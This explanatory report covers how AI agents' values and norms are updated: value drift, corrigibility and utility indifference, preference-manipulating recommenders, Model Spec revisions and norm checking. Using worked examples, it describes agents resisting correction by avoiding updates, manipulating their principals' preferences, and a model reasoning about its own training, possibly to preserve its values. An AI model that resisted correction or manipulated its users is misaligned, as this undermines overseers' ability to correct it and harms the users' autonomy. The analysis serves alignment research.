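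The river road is the robust choice for the school run. It scores 6.85 when averaged over the weights before and after the diagnosis, against 5.75 for the ring road. The parent gives up 0.4 points a trip while she still puts safety first, but avoids losing 2.6 points a trip if her priorities change before the car learns of it. However, the designer has to guess which sets of values to average over, and would probably not have thought to include quiet as a value.

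### How a car can keep up with its principal

A car can infer new weights from what its principal chooses. Programs that do this often assume that people usually, but not always, pick the option they value more. If *u* is a route's total score, one common formula is

$$P(river) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{river} - u_{ring})}}$$

With her old weights, the parent would choose the river road 40% of the time, and with the new ones 93%. Suppose the car initially estimates a 10% probability that her weights have changed to 3, 2, 5. Each time she picks the river road, the odds of a change are multiplied by 0.93/0.40, or about 2.3. After five such choices, the probability is 88%. If she then takes the ring road once, it falls to 46%.

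The calculation goes wrong if roadworks made her avoid the ring road, because the car would then mistake a traffic problem for a change in her preferences. The car also learns nothing about her preferences from trips where it picks the route, so it has to leave some choices to her. Norms can hide preferences too, since a driver may obey them only to avoid a fine.

Asking her directly avoids some of these problems. Her choices may show that the current weights no longer fit her behavior, but only she can tell the car that the missing value is quiet. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend questionnaires and focus groups while people try out a prototype, and continued monitoring after a product's release. For society as a whole, they suggest large surveys such as the World Values Survey, and a program called ValueMonitor that traces values in written sources even where the texts do not name them.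 But a shift in society's average values does not show whether this parent has changed her mind.

Questions also take people's time, so the car needs a reason to ask. Ajmeri and colleagues treat repeated objections to a norm as a sign of misalignment, and a car could use repeated conflict in the same way. Suppose the council closes the river road to through traffic in the morning, and the norm blocks the car's preferred route five times in a month. The car could then show the parent those five trips and ask what was wrong. If the trips were unusual, the car records the circumstances. If the car measured the wrong thing, it needs a new formula. If she cares less about clean air than the car had assumed, it changes the weights. If she still wants the river road, the car leaves her values as they are and asks the council to change the norm.

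The last option matters because people sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. If every conflict started a reflection that ended in new weights, people's values would gradually shift to fit the norms. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents, which leaves room for either side to change.

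### Assistants that hold people to their old values

If an assistant's advice also shapes what people value, an out-of-date record of their values can keep those values out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this effect at Google DeepMind. Every user has a personal assistant. *V* stands for the user's values and *M* for the assistant's record of them, which it updates at each step:

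$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

The learning rate λ sets how quickly the record catches up. The assistant in turn changes the user's values by

$$\Delta V_{AI} = \alpha\,(M - V)$$

where α is what they call alignment strength. They acknowledge that this is an unusual use of the term, because α measures how strongly the assistant pulls users towards its record of their past. If the parent now gives clean air five points, the record still shows two, and α is 0.1, the assistant pulls her down by 0.3 points in one step.

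Users also explore at random, move towards their neighbours' values, and learn from experience. Learning pulls them towards *E*, the values that would serve them best under present conditions, at a rate *w*. If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the user trails behind it by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\,w}\,v$$

An assistant therefore multiplies the lag by 1 + α/λ. At the model's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the lag doubles. Raising α to 0.5 increases the multiplier to six, and raising λ to 0.5 as well returns it to two.

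In one simulation, conditions changed suddenly at step 30 of 150. The values of users with α at 0.1 fit the new conditions badly at first but soon caught up, while those of users with α at 0.5 stayed far behind. The users with α at 0.5 also kept using their assistants, because people in this model give up an assistant only when its record differs from their own values, and here the record and the values went out of date together.

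In the equations for a single user, without neighbours or random exploration, a user with α at 0.1 and otherwise default settings closes 94% of the gap in the 120 steps after the shock. A user with α at 0.5 closes 63% in that time and needs about 350 steps to close 94%. In this version of the model, static alignment delays people but does not stop them from closing the gap eventually, unless conditions keep changing.

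Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive version in which α falls while the user is far from *E* and returns to normal afterwards. In their simulation, lowering α alone was not enough. The assistant's record stayed near the old values and pulled the user back towards them once α recovered, so λ had to rise at the same time.

A real assistant cannot measure *E* directly and would need a substitute. Even with a good one, the model treats wherever society is heading as the right direction. If a society were turning against the rights of a minority, a person who kept older values would count as poorly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this limit and note that strong alignment to past preferences might then be protective.

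The model also includes a theorem that any alignment strength above zero makes users worse off under steady change, but this follows largely from defining alignment strength as a pull towards the past. A simulation can show what its assumptions lead to and which settings to test first, such as strong influence combined with slow learning. Experiments on people are needed to test whether assistants affect them in this way.

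### Why an agent may resist a change

So far the car has updated its weights whenever it learned that they were wrong. A more capable agent might have a reason to avoid learning that its weights are wrong. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that almost any agent that maximises a fixed score will try to keep that score as its goal, because it will do better by that score if it continues to pursue it. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it.

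Suppose the car plans the next 100 school runs with the parent's old weights, and a garage is about to install the new ones. Without the update, the car would take the ring road every day and score 680 points. With the update, it would take the river road, which scores 640 by the old weights. A detour to avoid the garage would lose five points and leave the car with 675, which is still more than 640, so the detour is worthwhile by the old weights. The parent would be worse off, because by her new weights 100 trips on the ring road are worth 470 points and 100 on the river road are worth 730.

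An ordinary navigation program would not do this, because it does not plan around its own updates. Soares and colleagues say the problem arises only once an agent has enough autonomy and intelligence to consider such options. They doubt that penalizing such an agent for avoiding the garage would help. The agent would still gain from keeping its old weights, so it would have a reason to look for a method the penalty didn't cover.

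The designer could instead score everything after the update by the new weights. The car would then expect 730 points with the update and 680 without it, so it would have an incentive to bring the update about. It might frighten the parent with articles about asthma to make her order the update.

### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing both incentives at once. He imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity. An AI that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to seize the detonator first. Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button, and it works in the same way for a change of weights:

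$$U = \begin{cases} U_{old} & \text{without the update} \\ U_{new} + f & \text{with the update} \end{cases}$$

$$f = E[U_{old} \mid \text{no update}] - E[U_{new} \mid \text{update}]$$

The correction *f* is the difference between what the agent expects in the two cases. For the car, it is 680 − 730 = −50.

| Scoring after the update | Without update | With update | What the car gains by |
|---|---|---|---|
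| Old weights | 680 | 640 | Avoiding the update |
| New weights | 680 | 730 | Provoking the update |
| New weights plus correction | 680 | 680 | Neither |

After the update, the correction is the same whichever road the car takes, so it doesn't affect the choice of route. The detour would lose the car five points and gain it nothing, so the car takes the river road, as the parent wants.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot that changes jobs at a concert. It first hands out wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink, and later works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband. Staff check 1% of visitors at the door, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find. It earns about 0.50 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough,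 but 0.99 if it gives one to everybody. A correction when the robot changes jobs cancels the gain from the extra wristbands, so only accuracy counts at the door.

### What indifference leaves unsolved

An indifferent agent can still gain by controlling the conditions under which its values are changed. In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects five. It can also build an arm that presses its own shutdown button after tails. The button stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10 points. The correction that makes the agent indifferent gives it the same score after a press as it expects without one, so with the arm it expects 10 points however the coin lands. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. The car might similarly arrange to receive its update only if the traffic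 turns out badly.

Indifferent agents also have no reason to keep other programs correctable. Suppose the car hands some of its planning to a second program, and making that program accept updates would lower the car's score by one point. The car won't do it. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the loss is, because the correction makes up for whatever goes wrong after an update. *Human Control* (2023) adds that such an agent need not make sure it receives the right instruction. The car wouldn't hide from the parent's message, but it might not repair a broken receiver.

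*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version of the correction that compensates the agent only for what it would have expected on reaching the point where shutdown is possible. An agent may still gain by avoiding that point, just as the car avoided the garage.

Later proposals deal with some of these gaps. *Human Control* describes causal indifference, which gives agents a reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid creating programs that ignore them. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer that agents have an incentive to protect. His proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes", but in other universes stronger forces might break the layer.

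*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. The car then has no reason to avoid the garage, because it can drive there and refuse the update. The method then scores each plan as if the car were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus (one point in the table) if it accepts.

| Plan | Score by the old weights | Score after the transformation |
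|---|---|---|
| Go to the garage, refuse | 680 | 680 |
| Go to the garage, accept | 640 | 681 |
| Avoid the garage, refuse | 675 | 675 |
| Avoid the garage, accept any update that still arrives | 675 | 676 |

The car's best plan is now to go to the garage and accept the update. Hudson proves that the method does not reduce performance under stated conditions, and reports that it worked in simple grid worlds where standard training produced agents that resisted. The method relies on the agent's own predictions of what would happen if it refused. It also requires that the car lose at least a few points by preventing an update. An extension of the method covers any new agents that the first agent creates.

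### An agent that changes the person instead

All these corrections apply to a specific event, such as a visit to the garage, but an assistant that talks to its principal every day can influence her without any such event. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a program learns to satisfy people whose preferences it can alter.

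They give each state of mind θ its own reward function *R*, so a person may judge the same action differently before and after a change. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and rates it −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, though, and from then on he rates it +100. Suppose the designer adds up his ratings as he gives them:

$$U = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

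Here *a* is the system's action, *s* is the situation, and *t* is the time step. After three steps of conspiracy theories, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it rises by 100 with every further step. The system's best strategy is to convert Bob at once and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

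Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would try to keep him one. Their other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek who wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

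They compare eight objectives in all.

| Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at the time | The system gains by changing them. |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Those the person started with | The system may lock them in, or make the person miserable pursuing them. |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system does not help people improve on them. |
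| Present ones, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often the system can do little or nothing. |
| Present ones, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still use clickbait. |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it. |
| All those the person could come to have | Often the system can do nothing. |

The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a strategy only if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. If doing nothing means staying on the ring road, switching the parent's car to the river road fails this test, because her old weights favour the ring road. A third route that was as safe as the ring road and slightly cleaner would pass with both sets of weights. In Bob's case, the only strategy that passes is doing nothing.

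More information about people would not settle which influence is acceptable, because the analysis already assumes complete knowledge of how preferences change. The mathematics would also stay the same if Bob started out believing in a conspiracy theory, disliked hearing the evidence against it, and was glad of that evidence once he had changed his mind. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Many people would welcome that influence and reject the reverse, but the values −100 and +100 are the same in both cases. Anyone who prefers one to the other relies on a standard from outside the model, such as whether the system told the truth.

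Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They think AI systems might be able to help people in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count, as people already do for one another.

### Who should make the change?

One view is that an agent should revise its weights itself as it learns about its principal. Most people would not answer a questionnaire every week, and weights that change only on instruction go out of date. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a strong assistant does the most damage when this happens. The parent may have been choosing cleaner routes for months before she could have put her new priorities into words. The Dagstuhl working group also proposed that the agent revise its own values.

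Others would let only a person change the weights. The principal is responsible for what the car does, and she can hardly take that responsibility if its priorities change without her knowledge. An agent that revises its weights from her behaviour can also influence that behaviour. For instance, the car could offer the river road first every morning and then record that she likes it. Soares and colleagues add that an agent able to learn new preferences may still resist having the way it learns them corrected. If the car inferred her wishes by a faulty method, it might treat her complaint as more data and keep the method.

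Instructions are not a perfect safeguard either. The parent may approve a change without reading it, or ask for one because of what the car has told her. Tomašev and colleagues point out that human control requires people to notice when they need to override a system and to be able to do so. They warn that flattery from an assistant can make people less likely to notice.

Whether the car needs the parent's agreement could reasonably depend on the kind of change. The car could move one point between existing values by itself, tell the parent, and undo the change if she objected. It would need her agreement to move more than two points from the weights she last confirmed, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. It should also get her agreement before adding a value or changing what an existing one means, because it cannot reliably infer either from her choices. Any change to how it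 infers her values should need her agreement too, since an error there would affect every later revision.

Even a one-point change can alter the route, as it did when the car switched from the ring road to the river road with safety still at the top of the list. The car should therefore tell the parent both the new weights and what it will do differently. She may see nothing to object to in "clean air: 3", but she would probably have an opinion about a less safe route to school.

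## How are norms and values changed in agents built on language models?

A parent can check an entry such as "clean air: 3" because her car's program keeps its priorities in a table. Agents built on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they are given, have no such table. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers call these numbers weights too, but no single one stands for safety or clean air. To change what such an agent does, people have to train it further, change the text it reads, or put a separate program between the agent and the world.

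### Five places for a norm

Suppose a courier firm uses an agent built on a language model to plan rounds and write to customers. The council closes the river road to through traffic before 9 a.m., and the firm wants its agent to comply. The firm could put this norm in any of five places.

| Where the norm sits | When a change takes effect | How precise it is | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | After further training, often weeks | Low, because training one behaviour can shift others | Go back to a saved copy of the model and lose later improvements |
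| The developer's written specification | Once the developer trains the model on it | The text is exact but its effect is not | Restore the text, then train again |
| Instructions from the firm that operates the agent | At the next request | The wording is exact, but the model may misread it | Restore the old wording |
| The agent's stored memory | When the agent next reads the entry | Limited to one user or task, but the entry may be a wrong guess | Delete the entry and anything the agent derived from it |
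| An external rule checker | At once | Exact for whatever the checker can observe | Restore the old rule |

A rule checker can enforce the road closure by comparing each planned route with a map and a clock and rejecting the forbidden ones. It is a poor fit for "Be considerate to people who live along the route", so the firm has to put that norm in the model's instructions or rely on the model's training.

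The quickest changes are also the easiest to make by mistake or without permission. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. Restoring the old prompt stops new comments but doesn't undo the harm already done. Chan notes that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no measures against such changes. He suggests that companies could one day use signed hardware records to prove that the prompt in use matches the published one, although this might slow the system down.

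### How OpenAI revised its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the norms for its models in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each rule has an authority level that determines who can override it. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules, so a model should refuse a user who asks for help with a bomb. They can override the defaults, so a user who asks for a humorous insult should normally get one. Some defaults are harder to override than others. A model may adjust its tone in response to a hint, but should give up truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, which keeps those two from weakening unnoticed.

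This resembles Artikis's scheme, in which agents could replace some rules but not others. The hard rules also restrict the company. For example, OpenAI has committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, which rules out the fastest way of changing the objectivity norm.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's stated reason for the change, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

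The firm boundaries changed much less than the layout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts. The "red-line principles", which OpenAI (2025) had based on human safety and human rights, stayed the same. The order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users was essentially unchanged, and the Model Spec remained the only source of rules at the highest level, called root.

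OpenAI lowered one rule from root to user level. The rule requires the model to control the side effects of its actions, such as cancelling customers' orders while clearing a courier's diary. It kept much of its wording but is now less binding, because a user can set it aside with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do. OpenAI also has a root-level rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

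OpenAI added a section on human oversight. The model should support correction and shutdown, say when it disagrees, and not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. This last rule addresses a gap in utility indifference, which gives an agent no reason to keep other programs correctable. Other additions cover memory, social norms and people's ability to decide for themselves. For example, the model may warn a user who is about to send an angry email that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction that she will change her mind as her decision.

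OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts went beyond style, because "love humanity" and "be curious" had been whole sections and now survive only in part. If an organisation reviews changes of style less strictly than changes of value, somebody has to decide which kind each change is. If the people proposing a change decide, they can avoid the stricter review by calling it a change of style.

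He also criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they do not teach a reader or a model what to do in hard cases. As with the crowded meeting room in the simulated building, an example helps to define a norm only if competing interpretations of the norm lead to different answers.

### Reasons, rules and who can change them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the January version, emphasises that the document explains what the company intends and why. OpenAI writes the Model Spec chiefly for people, whereas Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution* primarily for Claude. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's document as more concerned with character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's revision may have widened that contrast,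 even though the revision organised the rules around values.

When a model is given written rules, someone who objects to a rule about side effects can find it, propose new wording and test whether the model follows it. OpenAI argues that a model told only to "be helpful and safe" would have to settle the boundaries itself, and people would have no text to debate. A description of good character is harder to revise one piece at a time, but the reasons it gives may help a model in cases that no rule covers.

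Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority and aims to make its other guidance and its training consistent with it. A change to the constitution should therefore lead to changes to both. However, the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. A firm that builds an agent on one of these cannot assume that every norm in the public text applies.

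Microsoft's specification is at an earlier stage. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company released a 37-page draft in September 2026. The draft focuses on meaningful human control over very capable AI and is meant to guide model development from 2027. People can still dispute its wording before anyone trains a model on it, when mistakes are easier to fix.

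The companies decide who takes part in these revisions. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Members of the public can comment but have no vote. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked them where they disagreed with the October version. Several Claude models helped to write Anthropic's constitution, which governs them.

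OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. They are supposed to follow the order of authority even where some people would dislike the result. This prevents a model from overriding a user whenever it believes humanity would gain. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on whether OpenAI has chosen good rules.

### Why a new text does not change behaviour by itself

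Publishing a new specification does not change a model that has already been trained. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the new text. In March it had given four reasons why such gaps arise.

The behaviour of OpenAI's models can differ from the Model Spec for two reasons. First, OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of what its models do. Second, training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with a rule. OpenAI treats such a conflict as a serious bug and corrects it by adjusting either the behaviour or the rule. Adjusting the rule can be right if the rule was bad, but it can also repeat the error of the ring-road program that raised the speed limit because cars were speeding.

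Training also cannot cover every situation that millions of users will create. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. If the courier firm's agent learns about the river road only from examples of deliveries before 9 a.m., it may learn to avoid the road altogether, which fits every example but makes afternoon deliveries slower.

Chan adds that a developer could respond to public criticism by changing the text of a specification but not the model, so outsiders would see a concession that had no effect on behaviour. He proposes that developers regularly publish how well their models follow each part of a specification, along with serious violations and the procedures meant to prevent them. He warns that developers under pressure to show good results might make rules vague or omit the difficult ones.

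OpenAI has published a test of this kind, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It uses 596 short conversations, written with the help of models such as GPT-5, to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec as it then stood. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a compliant model writes just one even though the user asks for three. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passed if the median was at least 6. People had checked the grading guidelines against sample answers.

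| Model | Answers that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better, partly because OpenAI had changed the rules after training the older models. GPT-4o therefore lost points for breaking norms that did not exist during its training. OpenAI thinks this effect is small and that most of the improvement is genuine. The comparison does not separate the two causes, but Guo and Wolfe could have done so by scoring every model against both the old and the new rules.

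The differences between the top scores are too small to interpret, because with 596 prompts, chance alone can shift a score by about three points in either direction. The top-scoring model, GPT-5 Thinking, also graded its own answers.

The test had fewer than three prompts per clause on average, which is the more serious limit for someone who has changed one norm. A model that follows a new rule only 70% of the time has a 34% chance of passing three independent prompts. The test also left out adversarial prompts and tasks in which a model acts as an agent, which OpenAI evaluates separately. The courier firm would therefore need its own tests before trusting its agent with a changed delivery rule.

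Compliance also has to be judged alongside how well an agent does its job, since an agent that refused every delivery would never break a traffic norm. Guo and Wolfe's test partly allows for this because the Model Spec includes rules about the quality of work. GPT-5 Thinking scored almost 30 points higher than GPT-4o on that section. Rehm's fishery experiment measured the outcome more directly, by whether communities of agents survived. It showed no clear gain from letting them write their own laws.

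### Changes that nobody decided to make

What an agent stores in memory can also change its priorities. Suppose the parent is late for a doctor's appointment and asks her assistant for the fastest route. If the assistant stores "prefers fast routes", it will give punctuality more weight on every later trip, although her own priorities have not changed.

OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec includes rules on how a model remembers and uses preferences, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick. The model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state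 its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. Users can also ask how the model used what it remembers, and it should answer fully and correctly.

These rules would catch the mistake about fast routes, but small losses can still build up through steps that each look harmless. Suppose an agent shortens its notes every week, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of dropping the words "before 9 a.m." from the norm about the river road. After a year, the chance that those words remain is only 7%. The firm can prevent this by keeping the norm in a separate text that the agent can read but not rewrite. Long conversations carry a similar risk. Chan points out that extremely long use can weaken a model's safeguards, and that tests with short exchanges can miss the effect.

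Further training may be harder to control if a model takes its own training into account. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes did so during reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model considered how its actions might shape future models, sometimes avoiding behaviour that training could reinforce and sometimes going ahead anyway. It also added warnings with training in mind, and asked for some outputs to be excluded from training or penalised.

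A request to penalise a bad answer could help the trainers. But a model that can predict which behaviour training will reinforce could also use that ability to preserve values the trainers want to change, much as the parent's car would avoid the garage to keep its old weights. These cases make that concern less hypothetical, because the model did reason about its own updates. They do not show that it was trying to protect its values, or that its choices changed what later models learned.

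### Drafting norms with a language model and checking them with logic

Researchers on normative systems have a possible remedy for the imprecision of text and training, in which a language model translates a norm from ordinary language into a formal rule and a separate program reasons about the rule. De Vos and colleagues explain that computers cannot readily work with laws and similar policies as written, partly because these are in natural language and partly because they refer to things a program cannot easily determine. They list Ken Satoh's talk "Compliance Mechanism using LLM" (large language model) at the Dagstuhl seminar, and one by Singh on using generative AI to build systems whose norms and values evolve.

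Suppose the ring road's council decides that emergency vehicles may exceed 50 km/h when answering a call. A language model drafts a rule that a vehicle is in violation if it is on the ring road, is going faster than 50 km/h and is not an emergency vehicle. The formal program confirms that the draft relaxes the old norm, conflicts with no other norm and complies with the city's charter. The council then puts the new norm into force.

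The draft is wrong because it leaves out the words "when answering a call", so an ambulance crew can drive at 90 on the way to lunch. The formal program cannot detect this because it checks the drafted rule and has no information about what the council meant. De Vos and colleagues call the missing step validation, which means checking whether a policy represents what the people concerned need. They distinguish it from verification, which checks whether the system as designed respects the policy, and from compliance, which checks whether actual behaviour does. The faulty rule could pass both of those checks.

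Even a low error rate matters if there are many norms. If a model translates each norm correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it translates all 100 norms in a set correctly is 13%. The council could ask the model to translate each rule back into plain language, but the model might restore the missing words because a reader would expect them.

A better safeguard is to have two different models draft the rule and use the formal program to search for a situation in which the drafts disagree. If only one draft omits the condition, the program will find a case such as an ambulance crew driving to lunch. A council member who can't read logic can still say whether that crew should be allowed to speed. The method fails when both models make the same mistake, so the council should also write some test cases of its own.

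The formal language can also cause problems. De Vos and colleagues point out that the Open Digital Rights Language, a widely adopted language for policies on digital data, has no formal semantics, meaning that its statements are not defined mathematically. Two checkers could therefore interpret the same policy differently, even if the language model had translated it faithfully.

While the system runs, a second translation is needed to turn events into facts that the checker can use. If a language model wrongly classifies the crew as answering a call, based on their messages, even a perfectly drafted rule will let them speed. The council can avoid using a model for this where it has a reliable record, such as the dispatcher's log. No such record exists for a value such as "act with care", so the checker would depend on a language model's judgment each time.

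Even so, a drafting error in a formal rule is easier to repair than an error in a model's weights. The council can read the rule, add the missing condition and leave everything else alone. De Vos and colleagues also note that an agent may justify a deviation by arguing that the formal policy omitted something the original allowed. If the formal rule had left out emergency vehicles, a fined ambulance crew could appeal to the council's original sentence. The council should therefore keep that sentence as the authority and treat the formal rule as a copy that may need correcting. Appeals reveal only the errors that make a rule too strict, though, because a crew has no reason to complain about a rule that wrongly lets it speed when there is no emergency.

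## How can a changed system be shown to remain fit for its purpose?

A road can stop serving its purpose even if the council drafts a norm perfectly, every driver obeys it and all the council's figures improve. The figures measure objectives, which are only proxies for the purpose.

### When the figures improve and the road gets worse

Suppose the ring road has two evening crashes a week, and the council then closes the ten quieter ramps every weekday evening, shutting out 4,000 of the road's 10,000 travellers. Assume that the risk per trip stays the same for everyone else, and that each traveller's chance of a good trip equals the road's success rate.

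| | All ramps open | Ten ramps closed |
|---|---|---|
| Evening crashes per week | 2 | 1.2 |
| Trips per crash | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Success rate | 86% | 96% |
| People who can expect a good trip | 8,600 | 5,760 |

Crashes fall by 40% only because there are 40% fewer travellers. The road is no safer for those who remain, and a third fewer people get a good trip. Some of those shut out will drive on side streets instead, and the ring road's figures do not include any crashes they have there.

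The council could add an objective that at least 10,000 people use the road each evening. But if taxis then brought in 4,000 airport passengers, the road would meet that objective even though the same residents were still shut out. Each new objective covers one omission, and nobody can prove that the list is complete.

Fairness raises the same problem. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, discuss an algorithm used to detect welfare fraud. Measures of fairness can conflict, and even with a well-chosen measure, the fairness of the whole system also depends on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice and whether citizens can object, supply evidence and appeal.

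Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016), in *Revani*, express what a designer of such a system can hope to prove:

$$Assumptions,\ Mechanisms,\ Norms \vdash Requirements$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the requirements follow from everything to its left. On the ring road, an assumption might be that the cameras work, a mechanism might be the barrier on a ramp, and a requirement might be that a lap takes no more than 15 minutes. The purpose does not appear in the formula, so even a valid proof does not guarantee that the system serves its purpose.

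### Do the new rules fit together?

The easiest check requires little more than the rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, using a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. They write the robot's norms as SLEEC rules, named after the five kinds of norm in the title. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but if the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

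Suppose a woman falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The robot must now call within two minutes but must not call for another three minutes. The second rule also prevents the robot from calling for an unconscious person, who cannot assent, although this is the kind of emergency the robot is there for.

Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to people who are responsive and shorten it from four minutes to one. This removes both faults, but after one minute no rule stops the robot from calling for help when a conscious woman has refused it. An exception for smoke alarms would have resolved the conflict and kept the ban at four minutes for her. A consistency check can confirm that a repair works, but people still have to compare it with other repairs.

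*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a program that checks for five faults.

| Fault | Example on the ring road |
|---|---|
| Two rules always conflict | Cars in the tunnel must drive above 60 km/h and below 50. |
| Rules conflict in some situations | Cars must make way for ambulances and stay out of the bus lane, but at rush hour the bus lane is the only free space. |
| A rule is redundant | A limit of 50 on the bridge repeats the limit for the whole road. |
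| The rules allow a listed harm | No rule stops a car from parking across a ramp. |
| The rules block an essential use | Closed ramps leave a district with no way onto the road. |

The last two checks come closest to testing whether the system still serves its purpose, but they work only if somebody has listed the harms and the essential uses. The program would flag the closed ramps if the council had listed "people in every district can get onto the road in the evening" as an essential use.

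In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of the program on 233 rules for nine systems, including the care robot and a hospital triage assistant. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand. The program then checked each system's rules in less than a minute. It found 20 conflicts that arise in particular situations and eight redundant rules, but no rules that always conflicted. It also reported 44 harms that the rules allowed. The people who wrote the rules judged 38 of these to be genuine gaps, with at least one in every system.

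In one system that keeps drivers attentive while they share control with a car, the rules blocked two of the system's main purposes. The conflicts were easy to miss when checking by hand, because each depended on two or three conditions out of 20 or more. Most repairs (60%) added a rule. A new rule can conflict with old ones, so the program has to check the rules again after each repair.

The study shows that careful people leave faults in their rules. Feng and colleagues checked only the rules, so the study does not show that the repaired systems behaved better. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the study, though they did not help develop the program. The method can miss some indirect conflicts, so it cannot prove that a set of rules is free of conflicts.

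### Can the system still do what it must?

Rules that fit together may still fail to produce the required result. Revani, the method of Kafalı and colleagues, tests this by model checking, in which a program examines every course of events that a model allows. It writes requirements in a logic where A means "in every possible future", E means "in at least one", G means "always" and F means "eventually". Two of the requirements in their hospital example are:

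$$AG(\neg disclosed) \qquad AG(disaster \rightarrow EF\ shared)$$

The first means that nobody ever discloses a patient's data. The second means that in a disaster, a physician must be able to share the data with the patient's family.

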